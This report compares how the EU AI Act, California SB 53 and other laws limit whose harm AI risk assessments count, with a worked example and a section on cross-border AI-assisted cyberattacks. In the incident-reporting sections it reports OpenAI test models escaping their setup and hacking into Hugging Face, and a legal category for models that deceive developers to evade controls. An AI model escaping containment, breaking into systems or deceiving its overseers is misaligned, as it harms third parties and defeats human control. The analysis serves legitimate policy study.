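# Geographically bounded risk assessment for AI models deployed worldwide

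## What is a geographically bounded risk assessment, and what can it miss?

A risk assessment for an AI model is a structured estimate of the harm the model could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and whether it is acceptable. The assessment is geographically bounded when it covers only harm within a certain territory, usually that of the government that requires it. Such boundaries are normal in law. Food inspectors in Denmark, for example, are responsible for the safety of what people eat in Denmark. The boundaries fit AI models less well, because people in almost every country use the same model at once, and what someone does with it in one country can hurt someone in another.

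The models this report covers are general-purpose. They learn from very large amounts of data and can then write, program, translate or make images. ChatGPT, the best-known service built on such models, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. In February, 100 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users were in India, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market*. So even the second-largest market, after the United States, had only about one user in eight.

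Leading general-purpose models are developed in far fewer countries than they are used in. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of them, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Cost is a large part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that has spent that much has a strong incentive to sell one model everywhere instead of training a new one for each market. Most governments therefore deal with models that are developed abroad and whose users mostly live abroad.

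### How an assessment works and who makes it

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI practice with the older safety standards of other industries and follows the same sequence of steps. The assessor first sets the scope, which covers what the system is for, where the boundaries of the exercise lie, who might be affected and how much risk is tolerable. The assessor then looks for what could go wrong and estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. If the estimated risk is above the tolerable level, the developer adds protections and the assessor estimates again, until the risk is acceptable or the developer gives up on release.

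The first step sets the territory that the assessment covers, and every later step keeps to it. If the scope is "people in country A", nobody looks for victims in country B, and the final step compares only the harm in A with A's limit.

Some industries set a numerical limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers seldom have such a limit and mostly use capability thresholds instead. If tests show that a model can, for example, give real help to a novice who wants to build a weapon, stronger protections become mandatory. These thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, which obscures geographic differences in risk because a model has the same capabilities wherever it runs.

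*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, estimates how much harm follows from those abilities based on the model's capability, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which it runs, and how well the surrounding society can absorb damage. Only the model's capability is the same in every country. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University goes further and argues that harm arises where technology meets people and institutions, and so is not a property of the model at all. The essay compares this to Hurricane Katrina, where the broken levee accounts for only part of the nearly 1,400 deaths. Weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure account for much of the rest.

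The companies that develop or deploy a model usually assess its risks themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects that they lack independence and much of the relevant expertise, which often belongs to outsiders who know the people at risk. Other scholars cited in the essay see no realistic alternative, because the private sector has the knowledge and the money. This debate makes little practical difference to most governments. The United Nations panel found that few countries have the specialists to judge a leading model for themselves, and that many rich countries lack them too. Without those specialists, regulators can at best read an assessment that a foreign company wrote.

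Assessment can start before development and should continue after release, when evidence from real use comes in. The assessment just before release matters most, because the company can still withhold the model. The version of Meta's safety framework that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes rules out releasing a model that reaches its "high" risk level. A company that launches in a hundred countries at the same time makes one release decision for all of them, whatever territory its assessment covered.

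### Legal reach and harm counted

A law's legal reach is easily confused with the scope of harm that an assessment under that law must include. Legal reach determines which developers, models and uses the law binds, including those located abroad. The scope of harm determines which people and places the assessment must consider.

Which developers a law binds and whose harm it counts are separate choices. Suppose country A regulates every developer in the world whose model people in A can use, but requires each to estimate only the harm to A's residents. The EU's AI Act is closer to this kind of law, since it binds foreign developers that sell into the Union but ties its term "systemic risk" to the Union market. Now suppose country B regulates only companies headquartered in B, but requires them to include deaths and injuries anywhere in the world. This law would cover worldwide harm from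 those companies' models even if B had only one developer.

The distinction matters because a law that applies to developers abroad can seem to protect people abroad too. A developer in California who files a form with A's regulator is subject to A's law, but nobody may have assessed how the developer's model affects people in Kenya, or even in California.

### Three things a bounded assessment can miss

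Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model, and the chatbot gives a patient wrong health information. Tran uses it to discuss liability, which is fairly clear for the local firm but unsettled for the American company that developed the model. The example also shows what a geographically bounded assessment can miss, since one limited to harm in the United States would not count this patient.

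**Spillover** is harm in one country caused by the use of a model in another. For example, a fraudster might use a chatbot to write faultless letters in a language he doesn't speak and cheat a pensioner abroad out of her savings. An assessment of how people in the pensioner's country use the model would miss this harm, because the fraudster used it elsewhere.

**Displacement** occurs when a harmful use, product or user moves to another market because one market became stricter. Suppose a country bans apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into nudes. The seller blocks customers there and spends its advertising budget in a second country instead. Harm falls in the first country, but a rise in the second offsets part of that fall. The leakage rate is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall at home. Companies can also relocate to avoid stricter rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage.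 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the problems that countries find harder to address without international coordination.

Displacement is harder to detect than harm abroad or spillover. All three require an assessor to look outside the area being assessed, but detecting displacement also requires comparing the harm that occurs under the rule with the harm that would have occurred without it. Even a perfect worldwide count of harm, taken once, would not show that some of it had moved.

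These gaps depend on where a model is used or where the harm occurs, and have little to do with where the developer is based, so some cases with a foreign element don't fall into any of them. Tran defines cross-border AI harm broadly, as harm whose impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state, and includes the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Because the developer was American, a court would have had to decide which country's law applied. But the mayor lived in Australia, and presumably so did many of the people whose opinion of him mattered, so an assessment limited to Australia could in principle have caught this harm.

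### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model has 400 million users, 40 million of them in country A. Users in A cause 2 serious harms per million users a year, and people in A suffer all of them. The 360 million users abroad cause 5 per million, perhaps because protections work less well in their languages or because fewer local institutions catch the damage. People in A suffer 5% of the harms caused by users abroad.

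| What the assessment includes | Calculation | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by users in A | 40 × 2 | 80 |
| Harm felt in A, wherever the user is | 80 + 5% of (360 × 5) | 170 |
| All harm | 80 + (360 × 5) | 1,880 |

None of these totals is a mistake. They answer different questions.

The count of 80 covers harms caused by people using the model on A's territory, so it is the right number for A's government to use when deciding whether to restrict the service at home. If A switched the model off inside its borders and nothing else changed, these 80 harms would stop, but the other 90 felt in A would continue.

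The count of 170 measures how exposed the government's own population is. Even a government that cares only about its own residents should want this number rather than the 80, because more than half of the harm to its residents comes from users elsewhere. One can therefore think a bounded assessment is too narrow without holding any view about duties to foreigners.

The count of 1,880 is the model's total harm, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to release it at all. Users in A are 10% of the total and account for about 4% of the harm. An analyst who took A's rate as typical and multiplied it by 400 million users would get 800, less than half the true figure.

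The choice of count can also determine whether the model passes the assessment. If A tolerates up to 100 serious harms a year, the model passes on the first count and fails on the second, even though the model and everyone's behavior are the same.

The result depends heavily on the 5% rate. Because nine in ten users live abroad, spillover exceeds home-grown harm once more than about 4.4% of foreign harms reach A. At 1%, spillover would add only 18 harms, and the simple count of 80 would be a tolerable approximation. Good real-world values for such rates are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a lack of evidence on how common different risks are and how much they vary between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The example also treats all serious harms as equally bad, which no real assessor would do, and it can't show displacement because it covers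 only one year.

### Safeguards in the model and safeguards around it

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from causing harm. Some safeguards are built into the model itself. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist known tricks, or try to make it unlearn what it knows about subjects such as biological weapons. These measures all shape the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it responds.

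Other safeguards are built into the service people use to reach the model. The company can filter what users type and what the model answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse, check who its customers are, or open a feature to a small group first. It can also use geoblocking, which means switching off a service or feature for users who appear to be in certain places. The crudest form is to stay out of a country altogether. For example, the world map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out countries where the company does not operate.

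Only service-level safeguards are easy to vary by country. A company can make a filter or an age check depend on where a user seems to be. A trained refusal is part of the model that every user gets, so to vary it by country, the developer would have to train, test and maintain separate versions of the model and make sure each user got the right one.

In the worked example, a filter that runs only in A can reduce the 80 harms that A's users cause, but not the 90 that come from abroad. Better refusals in the model itself could reduce all 1,880. Older safety standards also rank protection built into a product above guards added around it, because guards can fail or people can get past them. Ziosi and colleagues rank AI safeguards similarly, but warn that built-in protection is far from dependable in AI models. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent commercial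 models, and determined users can often restore abilities that unlearning was meant to remove.

Much of this presumes that the developer still controls the service, which isn't the case with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Tse and colleagues write that the developer of such a model can no longer watch how people use it, trace abuse to its source or withdraw the release, and that users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The largest open-weight models still take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect this misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But once someone has made a version that doesn't refuse, others can copy it.

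Sites that host open-weight models can take down harmful versions, which puts off casual users, but they can't remove the copies already on people's own machines in any country. The developer also has no list of users to sort by country, so even the worked example's figures of 40 million and 360 million would be guesses for an open-weight model.

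## Which harms do current laws tell developers to count?

Governments that regulate advanced AI usually bind foreign companies as well as their own. They differ far more over whose harm companies must count. The European Union ties its main category of risk to its own market. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds in deaths, injuries and dollars, without specifying where the victims live. South Korea's law applies to conduct abroad that affects its market or users, while China's rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

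China's interim measures have applied since August 2023, California's SB 53 since the start of 2026, and South Korea's AI Basic Act since January 22, 2026. As of December 2026, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are due to take effect at the start of 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

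The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An amendment that took effect in July gives companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The provisions on general-purpose models are among those still on schedule, according to Sarah Pearce of the law firm K&L Gates.

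### Who the AI Act binds

The *EU AI Act* (2024) binds every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the same rule. The rule applies whether the company charges for the model or gives it away in the course of business. A San Francisco developer that offers a free chatbot in Portugal therefore has the same duties as a developer in Paris.

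Article 2 applies more broadly to AI systems, the finished applications in which models run, than to general-purpose models. It also binds companies outside the EU that never sold anything there if people in the EU use their system's output, such as a recruitment agency in India that uses AI to rank applicants for a German employer. General-purpose models have no equivalent rule, so a developer that keeps its model off the EU market has no duty under Article 2 to assess it, even if users in other countries use it to target Europeans.

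The same article contains two exclusions relevant to harm abroad. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the intended targets of these systems are usually foreign. It also does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

### How the Act defines systemic risk

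The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level".

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the developer and the companies that build on the model.

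Read literally, this definition of systemic risk counts harm to people only through its effect on the Union market, even when the harm is an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. The wording probably has a constitutional explanation, since the EU has broader powers to legislate on its internal market than on health and security. A court may therefore read "market" broadly, but it would still have to find some connection to the Union.

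Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its chapter for the most capable models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, breaks the definition of systemic risk into three "essential characteristics" in Appendix 1.2.1. One of them is a significant impact on the Union market.

### A narrow and a broad reading

On the narrow reading, a developer can leave out harm to people outside the EU. Much of the wording supports this. Article 3(65) and Appendix 1.2.1 both refer to the Union market, and Article 55 refers to risks at Union level. Article 1 states the Act's aim as protection against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". Here "in the Union" could describe either the systems or the effects, but neither meaning suggests a duty toward people elsewhere. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*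 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) uses nearly the same phrase in its objectives.

Even the narrow reading covers some use abroad, because Article 55 includes risks from the use of a model without limiting where that use takes place. If someone in Brazil uses a model to shut down a Dutch port, the damage falls on the Union's market, so the developer has to consider it. In the worked example of a model with 400 million users, the narrow reading comes closest to counting the 170 harms felt in country A, wherever the user is. Counting only the 80 harms that A's own users cause would not be enough.

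On the broad reading, harm abroad also counts if it would significantly affect the Union. The Act defines risk in general as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and neither that definition nor the list of negative effects in Article 3(65) specifies where the harm must occur. Recital 110, which explains the provision, takes much of its list of dangers from "international approaches". The list includes chain reactions that could affect an entire city or community, without specifying that the city be European. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

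The Code's procedure gives the broad reading more support. Under Measure 2.1, developers first compile a list of possible risks and analyze the characteristics of each, including its impact on the Union market. Four risks bypass this test, because every company that signs the Code has to identify them for every model it covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
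- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The drafters have already decided that these four meet the definition. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm under Measure 3.4, which doesn't limit the estimate to Europe. One of the measure's sample formats pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but using euros doesn't restrict where the damage occurs.

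The two readings rarely differ on whether to include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An engineered pathogen released in Jakarta could reach Frankfurt within days, and malicious code can spread even faster. The readings could still lead to different estimates of the harm, since a narrow assessor would count only the expected deaths in the EU. But this seldom changes the outcome of the assessment, because under the Code developers should define their risk tiers by model capabilities and may add estimates of harm. A model that can give a novice real help with a pathogen falls in the same tier whether its developer expects the victims to be in Europe or in Indonesia.

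Manipulation is different because it can do great damage in one country and very little elsewhere, as it would if a group used a model to swing an election in Ghana. Every signatory has to assess manipulation, but Measure 2.2 largely lets developers choose the scenarios, so a developer could describe only European elections and claim to have followed the Code.

For risks outside the list of four, the Union market test applies in full. A developer would have to treat wrong medical advice in Swahili as a systemic risk, for instance, only if it significantly affected the Union market. The advice would probably fail that test on both readings unless the same fault also harmed people in Europe. The broad reading counts harm to many people outside the Union, but only where that harm also has consequences for the Union.

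The broad reading fits the four listed risks better, since the Code requires developers to assess them without a separate market test. For all other risks, the market condition is explicit and hard to interpret away. The Code's rule for doubtful cases doesn't resolve the matter, because it refers to both the definition of risk, which doesn't mention a place, and the definition of systemic risk, which does. In an accompanying statement with no legal force, the chairs who led the drafting described the governance of powerful AI as a global challenge and urged the AI Office to work with other jurisdictions.

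### Where place matters in the Code's procedure

The Code does not specify a language or country in which developers must test. Appendix 3.2 requires tests to match the "expected use context", and its examples are technical: access to the same tools and the same scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps). Although the phrase could suggest local testing, a developer that tested only in English with the right tools could argue that it had met the requirement.

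Other provisions weaken that argument. Developers must check how far people have bypassed their safeguards, and must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Their test results should also hold outside the test setting. If translating a request is a known way past a safeguard, a developer that never tries it will struggle to meet these standards. Appendix 1.3 also lists the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment a model may affect as sources of risk, without limiting either to Europe. These provisions give an AI Office official grounds to ask about other languages and countries, but a developer could point out that the Code never mentions them.

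**Model versions.** Before release, signatories give the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires it to describe the versions that are on the market "and/or used", including differences in their safeguards and risks. Suppose a developer runs a stricter filter in Europe than in Mexico. The better reading is that the Mexican version belongs in the report, at least if its users could cause harm in the Union. The word "used" has no geographic limit, and the Code's glossary defines "model" to include all the versions that together create the systemic risk, specifically including widely used versions and the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A narrower reading would leave the Mexican version out, because "market" in EU law means the Union market.

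The public may not learn of such differences. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU. Signatories must publish a summary of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again. Where necessary, it must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or keep it off the market. The Commission can order such steps too. Cornelißen reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said so at a press briefing on September 11, 2026, when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

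If "market" again means the Union market, a developer could switch the model off in Europe and keep selling it everywhere else, and users abroad would continue to cause harm in Europe. But the measure's opening sentence permits a signatory to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, and it sets no territorial limit on either activity. So a company that feared losing control of a model wouldn't comply merely by blocking European customers. Once it had left the Union market entirely, though, it is hard to see what power the Commission would still have over it.

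Measure 7.7 entitles the AI Office to an unredacted Model Report, except where national security laws that bind the developer require redactions. The exception also covers laws from outside the EU, so American or Chinese secrecy law can restrict what the AI Office sees. Such laws are most likely to affect results on nuclear and biological weapons, because realistic tests may involve classified information. Harms from these weapons are also among the most likely to cross borders.

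### Must a developer report an incident outside the Union?

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Measure 9.3 of the Code gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Reasonable suspicion that the model played a part is enough to require a report. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

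It is unclear whether a developer must report a death in, say, Brazil. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, and only one of these, the breach of fundamental-rights obligations, is tied to Union law. The definition sets no location for death, serious injury, infrastructure failure or damage to property. By contrast, a "widespread infringement" under the Act has to affect people in several Member States. Legislators set no such condition for serious incidents, which suggests that a death in Brazil counts. However, the reporting duty arguably exists to help the AI Office control risks to the Union, in which case a purely Brazilian incident falls outside its purpose.

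The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tells providers to report an incident to the authorities of the Member State where it occurred. If they don't know where that was, they use the business location of the organization that deployed the system. This assumes the incident happened inside the Union, because if someone died in Brazil, there would be no Member State of occurrence to report to. But the draft covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle whether developers of those models must count harms outside the Union. The main recipient of reports about those models is the AI Office, so a developer would know where to report a death in Brazil.

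The Commission published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models on November 4, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the Code. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the nine items that developers must supply, including the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the underlying cause. The list does not include the place of the incident, so a report could be complete without naming a country, though the description of the victims would usually reveal it. The omission is equally consistent with a worldwide duty, under which location is irrelevant, and with the drafters never having considered the question.

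Recent incidents raise other doubts about the duty to report. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test setup and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

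Article 55 applies to a model once it is on the market, so it may not cover a model that is only used internally. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI did file a report on the wiki incident, but nobody had stolen anything or demonstrated measurable harm, and it was unclear which obligation the company was fulfilling. By October 2026 the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Rules tied to the Union market can therefore leave gaps inside the Union too, because an unreleased model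 could break into a German hospital as easily as a released one.

The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows, because they start when it becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code suggests following police and media reports, social media and incident databases. A company that does this mostly in English may learn of a death in rural Brazil months later or not at all, in which case the ten-day reporting period never starts.

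### The Digital Services Act's explicit boundary

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is much clearer about place. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, wherever the company has its headquarters. An AI model falls under these rules only as part of such a service. Article 34 requires the company to assess systemic risks "in the Union" at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors.

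Article 34 also requires companies to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to a single Member State. A platform that checked its content filters only in English and German would have to explain how it had handled Slovak content. EU legislators had this model for a language requirement two years before they adopted the AI Act, but the Code's chapter has no comparable requirement.

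The same article allows a platform to ignore its failures outside the Union. If its Arabic filters work badly, it must assess the effect on Arabic speakers in Belgium but not on people in Egypt, though some improvements will help both groups.

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to notify the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but the Act has no general duty to report AI incidents. The notice goes to the Member State concerned, which can be where the crime occurs or where the suspect or victim lives. The contrast with the AI Act's reporting rules shows that drafters can cover cross-border harm in a single sentence.

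### American state laws

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size and cause of the harm, and the definition doesn't refer to Californians or to the United States. Harm counts if a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

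California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Three of the four kinds require actual harm, from a single bodily injury up to the catastrophic threshold. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach fell into any of these categories. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

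California law and the EU AI Act therefore differ in their central definitions. An attack that kills 60 people in Lagos meets California's numerical threshold just as it would in Los Angeles. Under the AI Act, whether the same attack is relevant to a systemic risk depends on how it affects the Union market.

The contrast is weaker for reporting, because the EU's definition of a serious incident mostly has no geographic limit either. Limits on a state's legal reach can also narrow what its law covers in practice. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, though this restriction doesn't affect whose deaths count. American courts also tend to presume that a state's laws don't govern conduct outside the state, but SB 53 regulates what developers publish and report. A company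 that left foreign deaths out of its catastrophic-risk assessment would have to assume a geographic limit that SB 53's definition doesn't contain.

The state laws' high threshold excludes far more harm than any territorial rule would. In the worked example, the model causes 1,880 serious harms a year worldwide. If these are separate events with one victim each, none counts toward catastrophic risk under SB 53, because none involves more than 50 people. The patient in Southeast Asia who gets wrong advice from a medical chatbot is outside the definition for the same reason, as is a patient in Sacramento who gets the same advice. The EU's definition can include such widespread, small-scale harm if it affects the Union market enough.

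SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government. Much of that activity, particularly military operations, would be most likely to harm foreigners. So although the law's threshold has no geographic limit, this exception mostly affects people abroad, much as the AI Act's exclusion of military systems does.

The duties attached to these definitions also differ. Large developers in California must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but the state doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Signatories of the EU Code commit not to continue with a model unless they have found its risks acceptable. This is a stronger obligation than California's, although the EU Code's definition covers fewer foreign victims.

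### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Large foreign companies without an office there must appoint a local representative. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report these measures to the science ministry. The Act refers to risks to human life, physical safety and basic rights but doesn't limit these to people in Korea. A foreign developer could infer such a limit because the Act applies to its conduct abroad only if that conduct affects Korea, but the inference is weaker for a Korean developer with customers in Vietnam.

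China's interim measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad, which the authorities can have blocked for breaking the rules. The measures expressly exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public, so a Chinese company with a chatbot available only in Indonesia has no duties under them for that service. SB 53 would require the same company to consider deaths in Indonesia if its model were large enough and California could establish jurisdiction over the company.

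The Chinese measures require providers to prevent content that endangers national security or social stability, as well as discrimination and violations of other people's health, reputation or privacy. A service likely to influence public opinion needs a security assessment. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. These duties apply even to a single illegal answer, with no minimum number of victims.

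| Law and status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Whose harm counts | Which incidents developers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with voluntary Code of Practice (in force) | Developers that place a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are; stricter duties for the most capable models | For systemic risk, harm with a significant impact on the Union market | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code; mostly no stated place |
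| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 (in force) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | People in the Union, with attention to regions and languages | No general AI reports; under Article 18, suspected crimes that threaten life or safety |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident; no stated place | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours |
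| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in revenue | Same incident threshold as California | Same incidents as California, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Same incident threshold as California | Same incidents as California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force) | Companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or users, including from abroad | Risks to life, physical safety and basic rights; no stated place | Developers of the largest systems must monitor and respond to incidents and report on their measures |
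| China's interim generative AI measures (in force) | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | National security, social stability and individual rights, for services offered in mainland China | Illegal content and illegal use of the service |

### How developers define severe harm themselves

The leading developers' own safety frameworks resemble the American state laws more than the AI Act, and none of them limits its definition of harm to one country. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives no number and refers to large, devastating and possibly irreversible effects on humanity. Google DeepMind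 ties severe harm to particular capabilities, such as substantial help with a biological attack.

The companies' thresholds are much higher than the legal ones. An attack that kills 60 people in Lagos would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths but fall far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition. The companies use their definitions to decide which capabilities to track before release, so they wouldn't necessarily ignore an event with a lower death toll. But a model could pass a test built around catastrophic harm and still regularly contribute to smaller disasters, at home or abroad.

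Thresholds in dollars are also easier to reach in countries where property is worth more, even when they aren't tied to any place. Suppose a cyberattack on a dam causes a flood that destroys 10,000 homes. If each home is worth $200,000, the loss is $2 billion, which exceeds California's property threshold. The loss would be only $200 million, below the threshold, if each home were worth $20,000, although just as many families would have lost their homes.

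## How does harm reach a country from a model used somewhere else?

Harm from a model usually involves a developer, a server that runs the model, a user and a victim, and each can be in a different country. An attacker in Peru could rent a server in Singapore, run a Chinese model on it and use it to break into the computer network of a hospital in Spain.

A territorial assessment can start from local users, which gave a count of 80 harms in the worked example, or from local victims, which gave 170.

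| Route | What can be abroad | If the assessment covers local users | If the assessment covers local victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Developer, server, attacker | Misses it | Includes the damage, but often not the model or the origin |
| Fraud | Developer, server, fraudster, bank account that receives the money | Misses it | Includes reported losses, but seldom the model's part in them |
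| Influence campaign | Developer, server, organizers | Misses it | Can include the posts, but struggles to measure their effect |
| Engineered pathogen | Everything before the first local infection | Misses it | Includes local cases only |
| Open-weight model put to any of these uses | Developer, download site, the user's own server | Misses it | Includes the damage, but the developer has no records to help trace it |

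Starting with victims is better for assessing spillover, but it is harder. Investigators of the break-in in Spain can see the damage and perhaps the address of the server. To learn who the attacker was and which model they used, investigators need records from companies in other countries, and sometimes nobody has those records.

### How an AI-assisted cyberattack crosses a border

The attacker picks a target and connects a model to an agentic framework, software that lets the model run hacking tools, read the results and choose its next step. The model then searches the target's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tries them one after another. It uses any passwords it finds to get further in, then copies data out.

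An attacker in another country may have to do very little if a model can carry out the attack. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described at a conference. Someone told a model to find a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert commands into a database. The attacker did not need to be in Argentina, and nobody there needed to use the model.

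ARTEX, a free tool for testing an organization's defenses, was released in July 2026 and drew more attention that autumn than any other framework. It runs on commercial AI models, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). A company that hosts such a model can in principle notice the attack and close the account. But attackers also buy access from illegal resellers, who pass other people's requests through their own accounts. The developer may then record the reseller's country instead of the attacker's, so its figures on where people use the model can be wrong.

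An attacker who runs a copy of an open-weight model has no account that the developer could close. Loui said that attackers get good results from easily available models such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek, because the safeguards on these older models are easy to overcome and a user whose request fails can start again. China's interim measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a copy of DeepSeek on an attacker's server abroad. The Argentina case shows how fast such an attack can be, but Johnson's article doesn't name the model used, so the case isn't evidence that an open-weight model made the attack possible.

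Withdrawing a tool after release does little to stop its spread. ARTEX was no longer available on the code-sharing site GitHub after October 8. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that a scan found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after October 8. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the figure measures how far the tool spread, not how many people used it in attacks.

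### How firm is the evidence from autumn 2026?

Reports from Britain, Japan and the United States described waves of attacks in autumn 2026. The reports differ in how closely they tie the attacks to AI.

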